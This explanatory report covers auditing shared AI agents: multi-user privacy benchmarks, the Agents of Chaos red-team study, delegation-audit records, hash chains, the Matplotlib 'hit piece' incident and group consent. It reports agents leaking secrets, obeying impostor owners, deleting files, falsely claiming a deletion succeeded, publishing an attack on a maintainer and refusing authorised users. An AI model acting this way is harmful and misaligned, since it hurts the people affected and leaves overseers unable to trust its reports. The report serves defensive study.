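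The study tested 26 models with invented users. In one test, the model had to pick out the valid requests from a conflicting set and carry them out. In another, it guarded a restricted item, such as a salary database, and had to serve authorised users while refusing others, some of whom lied about their permissions. In a third, it had to arrange meetings among people with different availability. The table gives scores out of 100 for six of the models. Privacy measures how well the model avoided disclosure to unauthorised users, and service is the share of authorised users who received what they asked for.

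| Model | Picking requests | Carrying them out | Privacy | Service | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.9 | 79.9 | 77.3 | 97.5 | 62.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.8 | 29.8 | 82.2 | 59.2 | 23.0 |

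A privacy score means little without a service score. GPT-5.6 Sol hardly ever leaked information, but it also failed about 40% of the people who had a right to it. Even strong models performed worse when users were in conflict. GPT-5.6 Sol carried out 94.2% of its instructions correctly when users agreed and 86.8% when they didn't.

Average scores can also hide when a leak occurs and how many conversations it affects. Across 215 conversations, Claude Sonnet 4.5's privacy score fell from 98.6 for its first reply to 77.8 for its last, so an auditor who read only the opening exchanges would have found almost no leaks. The model leaked information to at least one unauthorised person in 36.3% of the scenarios.

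The meeting test gives the clearest evidence that models have trouble keeping track of who said what. In a second version with the same calendars and constraints, a single organiser answered for everyone, and success rose by 15 to 32 percentage points in the four models tested. In one conversation, Llama 3 70B wrote that everyone could meet on Wednesday at 10:30, although a participant, Rupert, had just said he could make only 11:00 or 14:00. The final schedule listed Rupert as attending, and an auditor who saw only that schedule would have had no reason to doubt it.

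Labelling people more clearly doesn't reliably improve performance. When the researchers added a verified list of identities, roles and authority levels to the prompt, along with a procedure for resolving conflicts, Qwen3 30B improved by 7.3 points and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got worse by 5.8. The other two models showed no clear change. An auditor could still use the list to see which instruction should have taken priority.

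Another language model played the users in the privacy and meeting tests. When the researchers replaced it with a weaker one, meeting success fell by 3 to 28 points, so the absolute meeting scores are weak evidence of how agents would perform in real offices. The failure labels seem sound, because three people rated each of 60 sampled cases and 94.4% of their ratings supported the view that the response broke the stated policy or goal.

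### Leaks in groups and in private chats

*MuPPET* (2026), a benchmark for privacy in group conversations, compared private and group versions of the same situation. In the private version, the researchers told the model that only the last person to write would see its reply. In the group version, they told it which participants should not receive the information. Almost all the models leaked more in the group, where they had to keep track of who already knew something and who shouldn't find out.

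*MAGPIE* (2025) placed agents in a group chat where each could read the full history, for up to ten rounds. The four models tested leaked private information in 16% to 29% of cases even when no agent asked about it, and in 50% to 60% when the agents questioned each other. These models are now old, and the study had no private chats for comparison. It also counted only exact copies of a private value, so it would have missed paraphrases.

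The results from Yang and colleagues fit this pattern less well. They reran their privacy test without the legitimate users, leaving the model alone with the unauthorised person. Claude Sonnet 4.5 leaked less in private, as *MuPPET* would suggest, but the other three models leaked more. GPT-5.2 leaked nothing in groups but leaked in 32% of private conversations with the attacker. It did well in groups partly because it refused too much, fulfilling 60.3% of authorised requests there and 99.5% in private.

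The studies may disagree because *MuPPET* varied who could read a reply, while Yang and colleagues varied who took part. Yang and colleagues also scored the reply to each user separately, so they did not test what happens when everyone else can see an answer to an authorised person. Team channels usually work that way, so *MuPPET* is the better guide to them. But both studies used artificial conversations and the models differed from each other, so an auditor should test the agent itself, varying both who can read its replies and who takes part.

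One response is to take these decisions away from the language model. In *Harness-MU*, Fan, Nie and Dai (2026) built software that writes a permission record for each user before the model runs, listing their identity, authority level, permitted items and current risks. The software then has the model write each person's reply separately, using only that person's context, and blocks any reply that contains a listed secret the person may not see. Fan and colleagues report that, in tests with four models, the software preserved privacy under every attack in the benchmark by Yang and colleagues and raised the service score by 0.28 to 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1. The final check looks for listed text, so it could miss an unlisted paraphrase. The software also produces a separate reply for each person, whereas a channel needs one reply that everyone may read. The permission records are useful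 for an audit because they show what the software allowed each person to see when the agent replied.

### Agents of Chaos

Benchmarks leave out much of what can happen once an agent has a mailbox, a memory and coworkers who want different things from it. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) set up six agents and invited twenty AI researchers to use them and try to break them over two weeks.

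Each agent ran on its own virtual machine using OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to messaging, tools and memory. The agents had email accounts and used Discord, a chat service with shared and private channels. They could run any command on their machines and rewrite their own memory and instructions. Each agent had an owner, who set it up and controlled its permissions. Everyone else was a non-owner with no administrative authority over it. Agents called Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn ran on Kimi K2.5. Two others, Doug and Mira, ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and used a separate Discord server.

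The paper describes eleven main cases. The researchers ran the last one after the two weeks had ended.

| Case | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1. Disproportionate response | To protect a non-owner's secret, Ash wiped its own email setup, and its owner had to reinstall it |
| 2. Requests from non-owners | Agents did most harmless-looking things that anyone asked, including handing over email records |
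| 3. Sensitive information | Jarvis disclosed an identity number that it had earlier refused to give, along with bank and medical details |
| 4. Wasted resources | Two agents kept a conversation going for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens (the small units of text that models process) |
| 5. Overload | Agents stored more and more material for a non-owner until a mail server stopped working, without warning the owner |
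| 6. Provider's influence | Quinn's answers on politically sensitive subjects repeatedly broke off with an "unknown error" |
| 7. Social pressure | Ash made larger and larger concessions to a researcher whose privacy it had violated, and finally agreed to leave the server |
| 8. False owner | An agent accepted an impostor as its owner, deleted its files and handed over administrative control |
| 9. Cooperation | Doug taught Mira to download research papers, and together they solved the problems that came up |
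| 10. Outside rules | Ash followed rules in a document that a non-owner could still change, and removed people from the server |
| 11. False accusation | On an impostor's instructions, Ash emailed an invented accusation against a named person to its contacts |

Many of the improper actions would look ordinary in a log that didn't identify the requester. In one exchange, Ash gave a non-owner a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with that person, and then the text of nine unrelated messages. The access was improper because of who had asked for it, but the mail service's log would show an agent reading its own mailbox, as it did every day.

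An agent's first answer also did not reliably show what it could access. When a non-owner asked Jarvis to list the emails from a 12-hour period, it returned six, then eighteen when asked to check again.

The impersonation case shows why an auditor needs permanent identifiers. In a shared channel, Ash noticed that someone had taken its owner's display name, because the impostor's account still had its original identifier. In a new private channel, without the earlier exchange to refer to, Ash accepted the name and obeyed. An auditor who had only display names would see an owner who had decided to reset their own agent, but with the identifiers could spot the impostor almost immediately.

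For about six minutes, Flux mistook its own earlier Discord messages for those of a second copy of itself, and it posted its source code in public to compare itself with that copy. People also lost track of who was speaking. An owner shut Flux down after concluding that two agents were trapped in an endless exchange, but someone had been prompting them every few messages.

Ash promised to reply "silently via email only" but then posted the reply in a public Discord channel, revealing that a secret existed. It also published an account of its first week that named six researchers without their consent. Shapira and colleagues conclude that the agents did not reliably track who could see which channel. An auditor can find this kind of error by comparing where the agent said it would reply with where the message appeared, and checking who could read it there.

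Some of Ash's claims of success were false. After wiping its email setup, Ash reported that it had deleted the secret, but its owner found the message still in the mailbox on the provider's website. It also told a researcher that the record of their name was gone. It had removed the name from its memory files, but the whole conversation was still in the current session. It announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, then answered the next person who wrote. A transcript that ended with any of these statements would support the wrong finding. To catch the error, the auditor had to check the mailbox, the session or the messages that followed.

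The paper reports five cases in which the agents withstood other attempts. They refused to forge a sender's address or alter stored email, and rejected more than 14 versions of a request that claimed false authority. Doug and Mira also dismissed an email alleging that an impostor had taken over their owner's account, but they checked the claim by asking that same account. Their agreement rested on one source, which would have been worthless if the allegation had been true. In another case, a researcher separately asked Doug and Mira to move a file. Doug refused, but Mira did it. Doug warned Mira about the request in a shared channel, and Mira said it would stop complying with such requests. An auditor who had only Mira's conversations with the researcher wouldn't know why its behaviour had changed.

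The researchers looked for ways the agents could fail and did not estimate how often they would. The participants spent most of their effort causing trouble, and the team didn't document every unsuccessful attempt, so eleven cases against five is not a failure rate. The agents also had far more freedom than most employers would allow, and ran on early software with scheduling faults. The two models worked on different servers with different people, so they can't be ranked. The team has published the full log of the Discord conversations, so outsiders can check what people and agents wrote there.

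Several researchers failed to pass as an agent's owner before one succeeded, so an auditor learns little from seeing an agent refuse a single staged attempt.

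## Linking each action to a person, an agent and a permission

When Ben asked for the sales figures, the finance service opened the folder for an account and logged that account's name. Depending on how someone set up the agent, it may use Ben's account or a service account, which belongs to the agent rather than to a person.

### Borrowed accounts and service accounts

An agent uses a person's account through a token, a digital pass that gives software access without the person's password. The other service's log then records the agent's actions as the person's. Auth0's *Closing the Audit Gap in Human-to-Agent Delegation*, a guide from a company that sells login software, gives this as the main reason agents are hard to trace. An auditor who looks only at the finance log can't tell whether Ben or the agent opened the folder.

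An advantage of borrowing is that the finance service applies Ben's own permissions. If he can't open the folder, the agent can't open it for him, and the check happens in a system that the agent's vendor doesn't run. When an administrator removes Ben's access, the agent loses it too. Auditors can also trace every action to someone who agreed to share their access, which a credential shared by several people can make impossible. Auth0 recommends keeping all the tokens in one service that logs each time the agent fetches one. If the agent fetched Ben's token at 10:04 and the finance log has an entry under his name seconds later, the agent probably opened the folder, though Ben could have been working at the same time.

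When an agent works in a team channel, somebody has to decide whose account it uses. If it always uses the account of the person who set it up, everyone in the channel can reach that person's private files through it, as in the example of the finance chief's agent and the pay budget. If it uses the account of whoever spoke last, its access changes from one message to the next. A routine may also keep running long after the person who asked for it has logged off or left the company.

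Claude Tag has its own account in each system it works in. It posts in Slack as the Claude app, submits code through its own GitHub app, and queries a company's database under a service account that an administrator created. Anthropic says this design prevents people from using a channel to get into someone's private documents, because no personal credentials are involved. It also says that an administrator who revokes one of Claude's identities ends its access everywhere it used that identity, and that auditors can easily pick out the agent's actions because they appear under its own name in the other systems' logs.

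But those logs no longer show who made each request. The finance service records the same account whether the request came from Ana, Ben or the contractor, and the customer has no complete list of requests and who made them. The account may not identify the channel either, because Claude Tag has a separate identity for each private channel, but public channels in a workspace share one.

The finance service also can't refuse Ben if the request doesn't identify him. This is how a channel member who can't open a code repository directly can still read it through Claude. Anthropic calls this "unusual" but considers it necessary for agents that work with whole teams. Computer scientists have an older name for the danger, the "confused deputy", meaning a program that uses its own authority for someone who lacks it.

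Suppose three of the eight people in Ana and Ben's channel can open the finance folder themselves. By default anyone in a channel can instruct Claude, so the other five, including the contractor, can read the folder through the agent. The agent is working as designed, and the access log will show nothing wrong. The auditor has to compare the channel's members with the people who have direct access, then ask who approved the agent's access and whether they knew it would let more people read the folder. Administrators can prevent this by giving the agent access only to what the channel's least privileged member may see. On Enterprise plans, they can also limit who may use the agent.

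In direct messages, by contrast, Claude uses the individual's own account and connections, and that person's name appears on the result. An auditor who searches the finance log only for Claude's service account will therefore miss anything Ben had Claude do in a direct message.

Anthropic plans to add an optional check that lets Claude act only if both the channel's settings and the requester's own permissions allow it. That would stop the contractor from requesting the sales figures, but not from reading them after Ben had requested them, so the audience test would still be needed.

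For a shared channel, the service account is the better choice as long as another record preserves the requester's name. Borrowing a person's permissions suits work that only that person requests and reads. It is risky in a shared channel, even with a perfect log, because those permissions don't depend on who else is reading.

### The IETF draft

Whichever account the agent uses, the record of an action needs to name both the agent that acted and the person it acted for. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes a set of records built around that pair. It is an Internet-Draft, a working paper that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards.

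The first version, *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (2026), came out in May. The current version is dated 7 September and expires on 11 March 2027. It is still the work of two individuals, and no IETF group has adopted it. Kühlewind (2026), in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, asked in May for a session to form a working group, but the IETF declined on 6 July. No "IETF standard for agent auditing" therefore exists, even if a vendor advertises compliance with one. The draft is still useful as a design, although its field names are placeholders.

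It has four types of record:

- An *interaction record* holds what passed between people and the agent, such as a prompt, a reply, an approval or a refusal.
- A *delegation record* shows that one party gave authority to another, what the authority covers and when it ends. If the agent passes part of a task to a second agent, that handover gets its own record, and nobody may remove or reorder the earlier names.
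- An *authorization-transition record* shows a change in what the agent may do: its permissions before and after, what triggered the change, and who made it. By replaying these records in order, an auditor can work out which permissions applied at any moment, even months later.
- An *action record* shows what the agent did in another system, such as creating a calendar event. It comes from the point where the action took effect, and names both the agent and the person on whose behalf it acted.

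In the September version, Kühlewind and Birkholz add an example of why delegation needs its own record. Someone asks their agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the person ends up with a business-class ticket they can't cancel. Without a record of what each agent asked of the next, the person can't tell which company made the mistake or who owes them a refund.

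The records come from different systems, so each carries a trace identifier, a label shared by all records of the same task. Most also carry a parent identifier, which links the recorded event to the earlier one that led to it. Both identifiers can be sent in the header of a web request or inside the token that the agent presents to another service.

The recorder should also be separate from the agent, so that a single fault is less likely to affect both. Kühlewind and Birkholz propose that an independent service put the records into a standard form, sign them and store them. They also allow each agent to run its own store and send copies to the agents it deals with, but acknowledge that this requires more trust in whoever runs the agent. If one company runs both the agent and the recorder, an auditor should treat them as one source unless somebody outside the company holds a copy.

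The sample records don't fit a shared agent perfectly, because the "on behalf of" field names only one person and the parent field only one event. The document posted in Ana and Ben's channel had two requesters and stemmed from two earlier messages. A team that adopts the format should allow a list in both fields. Otherwise the software will probably keep only the latest request, and the record won't name Ana.

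### Seven records for forty chairs

Elif and Greta are in the channel for planning the office move. On 16 March, Elif asks the agent to order 40 chairs. The agent can prepare orders in the company's purchasing system but can't place them without approval from Greta, who holds the budget. Each record of this request carries the trace identifier T-908.

| Record | Parent | Time | Made by | Who acted | What it holds |
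|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| int-1 (interaction) | None | 10:02 | Chat platform | Elif | Asks the agent to order 40 chairs |
| int-2 (interaction) | int-1 | 10:04 | Chat platform | Agent, for Elif | Asks Greta to approve draft order D-17, for €5,200 |
| int-3 (interaction) | int-2 | 10:09 | Chat platform | Greta | Approves D-17 |
| del-1 (delegation) | int-3 | 10:09 | Login service | Greta | Authorises the agent to place D-17, up to €5,200, until 10:30 |
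| aut-1 (authorization transition) | del-1 | 10:09 | Login service | Greta | Agent's permission changes from "prepare orders" to "prepare orders, place D-17" |
| act-1 (action) | int-1 | 10:10 | Purchasing system | Agent, for Elif | Places D-17 as order 5531 |
| aut-2 (authorization transition) | aut-1 | 10:30 | Login service | None (expiry) | Agent's permission returns to "prepare orders" |

The auditor follows the parent identifier in act-1 to int-1 and finds Elif's request. The trace identifier leads to the other records, including Greta's approval and the permission that applied at 10:10. Someone who read only act-1 would learn that the agent had acted for Elif and might conclude that she had authorised the spending.

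Greta's approval refers to a numbered draft, so it is more precise than a thumbs-up on a message that someone might later edit. Auth0 describes a way to enforce such approvals. The agent asks for permission, the person responds on their phone, and the agent receives a token only if the person approves. Refusals and requests that expire unanswered leave entries too.

Now suppose the software that connects the agent to the purchasing system drops the header with both identifiers. The purchasing system still logs that the agent's service account placed order 5531 for 40 chairs at 10:10, at a cost of €5,200. The other six records still fit together. But the auditor can no longer join the purchase to the request and the approval, because this condition has nothing on its left-hand side:

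`act-1.trace_id = int-1.trace_id`

The auditor can show that Elif asked for chairs, that Greta approved an order, and that the service account bought chairs, but not that the request, approval and purchase belong together. If the account had placed only one order that morning, the time and price would leave little doubt that they do. If another channel had also ordered 40 chairs at the same price through the same account, either order could be the one Greta approved, and the other might have had no approval.

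If the purchasing record had lost only its trace identifier, an auditor could still follow the parent identifier to int-1, and from there to the other records. But the two identifiers are often sent in the same header, so the system may lose both at once. It therefore makes sense to keep a second link that doesn't depend on the header. When the purchasing system returns "order 5531" to the agent, the number should go into the transcript, so that an auditor can search for it there and in the purchasing records.

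A trace identifier also weakens privacy, because anyone with logs from several services can use it to follow one person's activity across all of them. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest encrypting the identifier so that only a chosen auditor can read it. They also suggest replacing the list of earlier participants with a meaningless code when a task leaves the company, and keeping the key to that code inside the company.

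### What else to log

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, lists seven kinds of information to log around each tool call. An auditor can use these records to establish who asked for an action, who approved it and when the agent acted, but not whether the agent did the task correctly, for example whether it ordered the right chairs.

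| Field | What it would hold for the chairs |
|---|---|
| Intent | Elif's message and the task the agent took from it |
| Authorization context | The people and agents in the chain, the spending limit and the expiry time |
| Tool inputs | The completed order form, with sensitive details removed |
| Tool outputs | The order number, delivery date and any warning from the purchasing system |
| State of the delegation chain | Who had given authority to whom at 10:10, as well as the final token |
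| Policy decisions | The rule that required Greta's approval, and the result of the check |
| Provenance links | The catalogue page and earlier messages that led the agent to this chair and price |

Provenance links take the most resources to store and search, so Surapani and colleagues discuss keeping them in full only for risky actions and summarising the rest. For a shared agent, the savings might not justify the lost detail. If the agent chose the chair because of something Femi wrote in February, a provenance link may be the only sign that Femi had any part in the decision.

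Surapani and colleagues call it an "attribution gap" when an action comes from a valid, known account but nobody can trace it to a task a person authorised. They cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata, in which only 28% of organisations could trace agent actions to a responsible person in all their environments. They infer that accountability may be missing in about three-quarters of deployments. This overstates the finding, because the survey counted organisations rather than deployments, and an organisation that can trace actions in nine systems out of ten also falls outside the 28%.

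Many developers already collect traces to find faults. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes shared names for the fields in traces so that different companies' tools can read them. In OpenTelemetry, a trace is a set of spans with the same trace identifier, and each span is a timed record of one operation. *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines spans for creating an agent, invoking an agent, running a workflow and executing a tool. It includes fields for the agent's identifier, name, version and description, and for the inputs and results of tool calls.

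An auditor shouldn't assume that these names are stable. Greptime (2026), a database company, reported that the conventions were still in "Development" in May, with no public date for a stable version. One update replaced the field that named the model's provider, and another split the span for invoking an agent in two. The conventions have since moved to a separate repository (OpenTelemetry, *Moved*). A search written for June's traces could miss the same kinds of events in March's, so the audit should note which version of the conventions each batch uses.

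The larger problem is that the conventions mainly serve developers. TinyFish's *The OTel GenAI Spec Has an Implicit Reader* points out that the agent fields identify the software that ran but not who authorised it, or under what limits. A trace of the chair order could be complete by OpenTelemetry's standards without mentioning Elif or Greta. Kühlewind and Birkholz likewise think existing methods for passing trace identifiers between systems need extra fields for identity, delegation and permission. A team that already uses OpenTelemetry can add its own fields for the requester, the approver and the approval record, which is probably easier than building a second logging system.

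### Hash chains

These records are of little use to an auditor if someone can change them first. A hash chain makes later changes detectable. It uses a hash function, which turns any text into a short string of fixed length. The same text always gives the same string, and even a tiny change gives a different one. With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly find a second text that produces the same string.

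Let $r_i$ be the $i$th record in the log and $H$ the hash function. The chain starts from a fixed value $h_0$, and each new hash covers the record together with the previous hash:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, r_i)$$

The symbol $\|$ means that one piece of text follows the other. The purchase is $r_6$ in the order of the table. If someone changes its price from €5,200 to €2,500 a month later, $h_6$ no longer matches, and neither does $h_7$, which depends on it. Deleting the record or swapping it with another would also break the chain.

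Anyone who controls the whole log can get around this by changing the price and recalculating every later hash, which leaves the chain consistent. To catch this, someone outside that person's control has to hold a copy of a recent hash, such as $h_7$, so that the auditor can recalculate the chain from the records and compare the result with the copy. A transparency log is a more formal version, in which a separate service keeps a register that only allows additions and issues a receipt for each entry. Even emailing the day's last hash to the auditor every evening would help. All of these methods protect only records made before the last outside copy, so with a daily email, someone could still rewrite or delete the afternoon's entries before that evening's email is sent.

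A matching hash proves that nobody has altered the records since the outside copy was made. It does not prove that the records were true or complete to begin with. When Ash reported that it had deleted a secret that was still in the mailbox, a hash chain would have preserved the false report. If the purchasing system never recorded a second order, the chain has no gap, because each hash covers only the records that someone put in.

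Kühlewind and Birkholz would combine transparency logs with attestation, which is signed evidence of what software made a record and how it was configured at the time. Attestation can help show that a record came from the approved recorder and not from a modified copy. The draft still does not solve the problem of a service that refuses to record what happened, or of operators who all collude. The auditor has to deal with these cases by comparing independent sources and planting known actions.

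Signatures have a similar limit when they stand for a person's approval. Surapani and colleagues distinguish proof that someone's cryptographic key signed a record, which existing methods can provide, from proof that the person intended what followed, which is an open problem. If Greta signs D-17, the signature shows that her key approved €5,200 for chairs, but not that she noticed the delivery address was the old office.

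### The Matplotlib case

In the cases so far, the people who might need to identify someone could at least ask the company that runs the agent. Scott Shambaugh didn't know whom to ask when an agent called MJ Rathbun attacked him in a blog post in February 2026. Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of Matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts, had closed the agent's request to change the library's code. Matplotlib required a human to be involved in new contributions, and the maintainers had set aside this small task to help new programmers learn. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Willison, 2026) describes how the agent's GitHub account, crabby-rathbun, replied with a link to the post, which accused Shambaugh of prejudice.

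Everyone could see which account had submitted the code and linked to the attack, but not who ran the agent. Shambaugh, in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, wrote a few days later that nobody had claimed the agent and that there was "zero traceability" to a person. This is an extreme case of the weakness of service accounts, because there was no employer or administrator who could identify that person.

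With help from a reader, Shambaugh collected public timestamps of the account's GitHub actions and found 59 hours of continuous activity, at regular intervals day and night. The attack came eight hours into that stretch. People need sleep, so this is good evidence that software was doing the work, but it doesn't show whether a person had told the software to retaliate.

The operator came forward anonymously six days after the attack. In a statement that Shambaugh published, they said they had not ordered the post or read it before the agent published it, and that they usually gave the agent instructions of five to ten words. They had run the agent on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts. They had switched between models from several providers, so no single company could see everything it did.

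Shambaugh had asked anyone who claimed the agent to prove it by posting a unique key through one of its accounts. The operator showed that they could publish on the agent's blog. That is good evidence that they controlled the blog, but not of who they were or what they had told the agent earlier. Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an agent. These are personal estimates by the target of the attack, though he gave evidence for each possibility and noted that the operator's account might be invented. He had no logs beyond the agent's actions on GitHub.

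The operator's own logs might have settled much of this, but only if someone could show that the operator hadn't edited them afterwards. Even an honest operator would have had trouble tracing changes to the agent's personality, which came from a text file that both the operator and the agent could edit. The operator didn't know when the lines "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" were added. To link an agent's conduct to a person, an auditor needs records of the agent's actions and dated versions of its instructions that name the author of each change.

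Shambaugh wants rules that make agents identifiable and their owners traceable, with platforms responsible for enforcing them. The IETF draft wouldn't have forced this operator to do anything, since it depends on people agreeing to keep records. A company whose agent writes to outsiders can put a contact address and a reference number on everything the agent publishes, without waiting for rules like Shambaugh's. The number doesn't have to reveal that Elif made the request, as long as the company can use it to find the trace.

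## Telling people and obtaining consent

A log detailed enough to show that Greta approved the chairs at 10:09 also shows that she was working then and took five minutes to answer. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, report on a three-day workshop where thirty experts discussed such problems. They describe a paradox in which the logging that makes an agent accountable can become surveillance, and they doubt that engineering alone can balance accountability and privacy.

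Notice means telling people that an agent is present, what it records and who can read the record. Consent means agreeing after a real chance to refuse. Legal permission means that the law allows the recording, which it sometimes does without anyone's consent. For example, an employer may be entitled to keep an access log that every employee dislikes. Everyone in Ana and Ben's channel could agree to let the agent summarise complaints, but their agreement wouldn't cover the customer with the medical device.

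An auditor should look for evidence of notice and consent separately. A banner in a meeting is evidence of notice, but it is poor evidence of consent if the people who saw it had to attend.

| Person | What they usually know | What refusing would take |
|---|---|---|
| Whoever invites the agent | What it does, and the vendor's terms if they read them | Not inviting it |
| Other members | That it is there, once it posts | Asking colleagues to remove it, or leaving a channel they need for work |
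| Guests | Perhaps only its name in the member list | Objecting to a customer's or client's tools |
| Later joiners | Little about what the group agreed before they came | Reopening a decision that everyone else considers settled |
| Bystanders | Often nothing | Noticing the microphone, then leaving or asking someone to turn it off |
| People only mentioned | Nothing, unless somebody tells them | Finding out first |

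Companies often rely on the person who invited the agent, and so wants it there, to ask others for consent. For example, the notetaking company Otter.ai's privacy policy makes customers responsible for obtaining consent from "co-workers, friends or other third parties", according to Mondaq's *The First Major AI Meeting Assistant Lawsuit*. Guidance for wearable assistants may similarly rely on wearers to alert people nearby, but Chen and colleagues cite earlier researchers who doubt how reliably wearers do this.

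In some settings, proper consent may be very hard to obtain. A recording in a children's emergency department can capture the clinicians, the parents and the child. There may be no time to ask before treatment starts, and a parent who depends on the staff may not feel free to refuse. De Masi, Manzano and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who Is in the Room?* that the design and governance of systems that make such recordings have largely left out all three groups.

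### How a group can decide

The strictest option is unanimous consent. *Speak for Me* (2026) describes an agent that takes part in a meeting on someone's behalf, and would require "explicit, recurring consent" from everyone present before anyone used it live. The agent might make a point that the person it represents never made, so the other participants have a stake in whether it speaks. Unanimity protects the most reluctant person and suits small, sensitive conversations. But it lets each person veto a tool that everyone else may want, and colleagues will often know who vetoed it.

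It also becomes harder to reach as the group grows. If each of $n$ people agrees with probability $p$, independently of the others, the probability that all of them agree is

$$P(\text{all agree}) = p^n$$

With $p = 0.9$, five people all agree about 59% of the time, ten people about 35%, and twenty about 12%. For all ten people to agree 90% of the time, each would have to agree with a probability of almost 0.99.

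Real agreement rates may be lower than 0.9. *REMORA* (2026), a paper about a voice-based memory assistant, surveyed 50 people, and 64% answered "yes" or "maybe" to an assistant that listens with consent. Even if every "maybe" became a "yes", ten such people would all agree only about 1% of the time. The answer also depends on the terms. *AutoMeet* (2025), a study of meetings in automotive engineering, asked 41 people about a recording that the company would use only to produce the minutes and then delete. At least half gave the most favourable of four answers. The most common reason against recording was protecting personal or confidential data.

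The formula assumes that people decide independently, which is unrealistic for colleagues who talk to each other. Suppose that in half of all teams everyone is certain to agree, and in the other half each person independently agrees with probability 0.8. The average probability of agreeing is still 0.9, but a team of ten now agrees unanimously about 55% of the time. Social pressure can also make unanimity more common, so a long run of unanimous votes may mean that people didn't feel able to refuse. An auditor can ask whether anyone has ever refused and what happened afterwards.

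A second option is individual opt-in, where the software removes the content of anyone who declines, so one refusal doesn't stop everyone else from using the agent. Removing the right content is difficult. Chen and colleagues found a few working tools, such as audio filters that keep only the owner's voice and software that crops camera images before uploading them. Most other ideas for bystanders, including real-time consent and ways to opt out, were still proposals. Some filters could also create a new privacy problem, because software may need a sample of a person's voice to exclude it.

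Notice with a right to object is much easier to run. The meeting agent in *Jarvis* (2026) follows the custom of AI notetakers, where someone discloses the agent and participants consent by joining. This works for a meeting of any size, but joining is weak consent when attendance is part of someone's job. The agent can also raise a virtual hand and wait for the group to let it speak. That gives people some control over whether it corrects a colleague in front of everyone, though by then it has already listened to the conversation.

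The right to object is more useful if people can exercise it on the spot. According to MoFo, a law firm, some notetakers let every participant pause or stop the transcription, while others leave the settings to the host or subscriber. These controls don't help passers-by who don't know that a device is recording them. *Overhearing LLM Agents* (2025) raises this problem about assistants that listen in the background and calls for consent mechanisms that inform all parties, but a person walking past a microphone has little time to read a notice.

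Finally, an employer or elected representatives can decide for the group. Representatives can negotiate limits that one employee probably couldn't get, such as a ban on using the log in performance reviews, and nobody has to refuse in front of a manager. An employer that decides alone is weighing its own interests against those of people who depend on it. Neither the employer nor the representatives represent the guest, the customer or the visitor in the background, and representatives may give up something that matters a great deal to a few members.

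For a workplace channel, the most practical choice is probably a negotiated decision with clear notice to everyone and a way for individuals to object. The auditor should test the objection process with an invented user, checking that someone acts on the objection and that the text disappears from every place the agent stores it.

### PegasusAI Studio's consent mark

*Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes a careful version of individual opt-in. PegasusAI Studio is a web platform where scientists use AI agents to build and run large computations on shared machines. Its guided tour asks each user whether the platform may record the text of their conversations with the assistant. Neither answer is preselected, and the tour keeps asking until the user chooses one. A notice at the end lists what the platform records.

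The software records on every span in a trace whether the user has consented. If it can't read the user's setting, it treats this as no consent. A central collector removes prompts, replies and tool inputs from any trace that isn't marked with consent. Users can change their choice in the settings, and the platform then restarts the agent so that the change takes effect immediately. The collector checks the mark separately in case part of the system still has the old setting.

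A mark on each record also helps an auditor see which choice the software applied when it made the record. The current setting shows only what someone agrees to today.

Even when users refuse consent, the platform keeps usage figures for each person, such as token counts, sessions and how long tool calls took. It also records every failed run, including whether the user asked the assistant about it. These records contain none of the user's text, but administrators can see how much someone uses the assistant and how often their runs fail. On the public version, a filter also scans every prompt for attacks before it reaches a model, so software still reads the prompts of users who refuse. None of the paper's four research questions concerns the consent mechanism, so its case studies are weak evidence that the mechanism works reliably.

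### When one person withdraws from a shared conversation

Each PegasusAI user works in a separate container that only they and administrators can access. The user's consent can therefore cover a conversation, except for anything they write about other people. In a team channel, however, a single span may contain several people's words.

Suppose the team planning the office move adopts this mechanism and everyone except Femi agrees. The move is due on Friday 17 April. Femi writes in the channel that a court hearing falls on that day. Elif tells the agent to change the booking to Thursday because of Femi's hearing, and the agent does so.

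| What the software removes | What remains about Femi | What an auditor can no longer see |
|---|---|---|
| Femi's message | Elif's message still mentions the hearing | Femi's exact words |
| Every message that mentions Femi | Nothing in the text | Who asked for the new date |
| The whole conversation | Nothing in the text | Who asked, why, and what the others said |
| The reason, wherever it appears | That Femi wasn't available on Friday | What made Femi unavailable |

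Removing only the reason protects Femi reasonably well and keeps Elif's name on the request. It is also the hardest option to automate, because Elif might have referred to the reason indirectly, as "the thing at the courthouse". Detectors like AudAgent's miss too much personal data to do this alone, so someone would have to check the result and would then read what Femi didn't want recorded.

The software could instead remove the text of any span unless everyone who contributed to it had agreed. That would turn individual opt-in back into a requirement for unanimity. If ten people contributed to each span and each agreed independently with probability 0.9, about 65% of the spans would lose their text. The rule also wouldn't protect someone the group only talks about, since that person has no account in which to set a preference.

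Handling a later withdrawal of consent is even harder. PegasusAI's collector strips text only as traces arrive, so the team has to delete stored text separately. By then, a shared agent may have mentioned Femi's hearing in a summary, a memory note and an email to the removal company. Before deleting the transcript, the team needs to use it to list these copies. It also has to tell Femi which copies it can't retrieve, such as the email.

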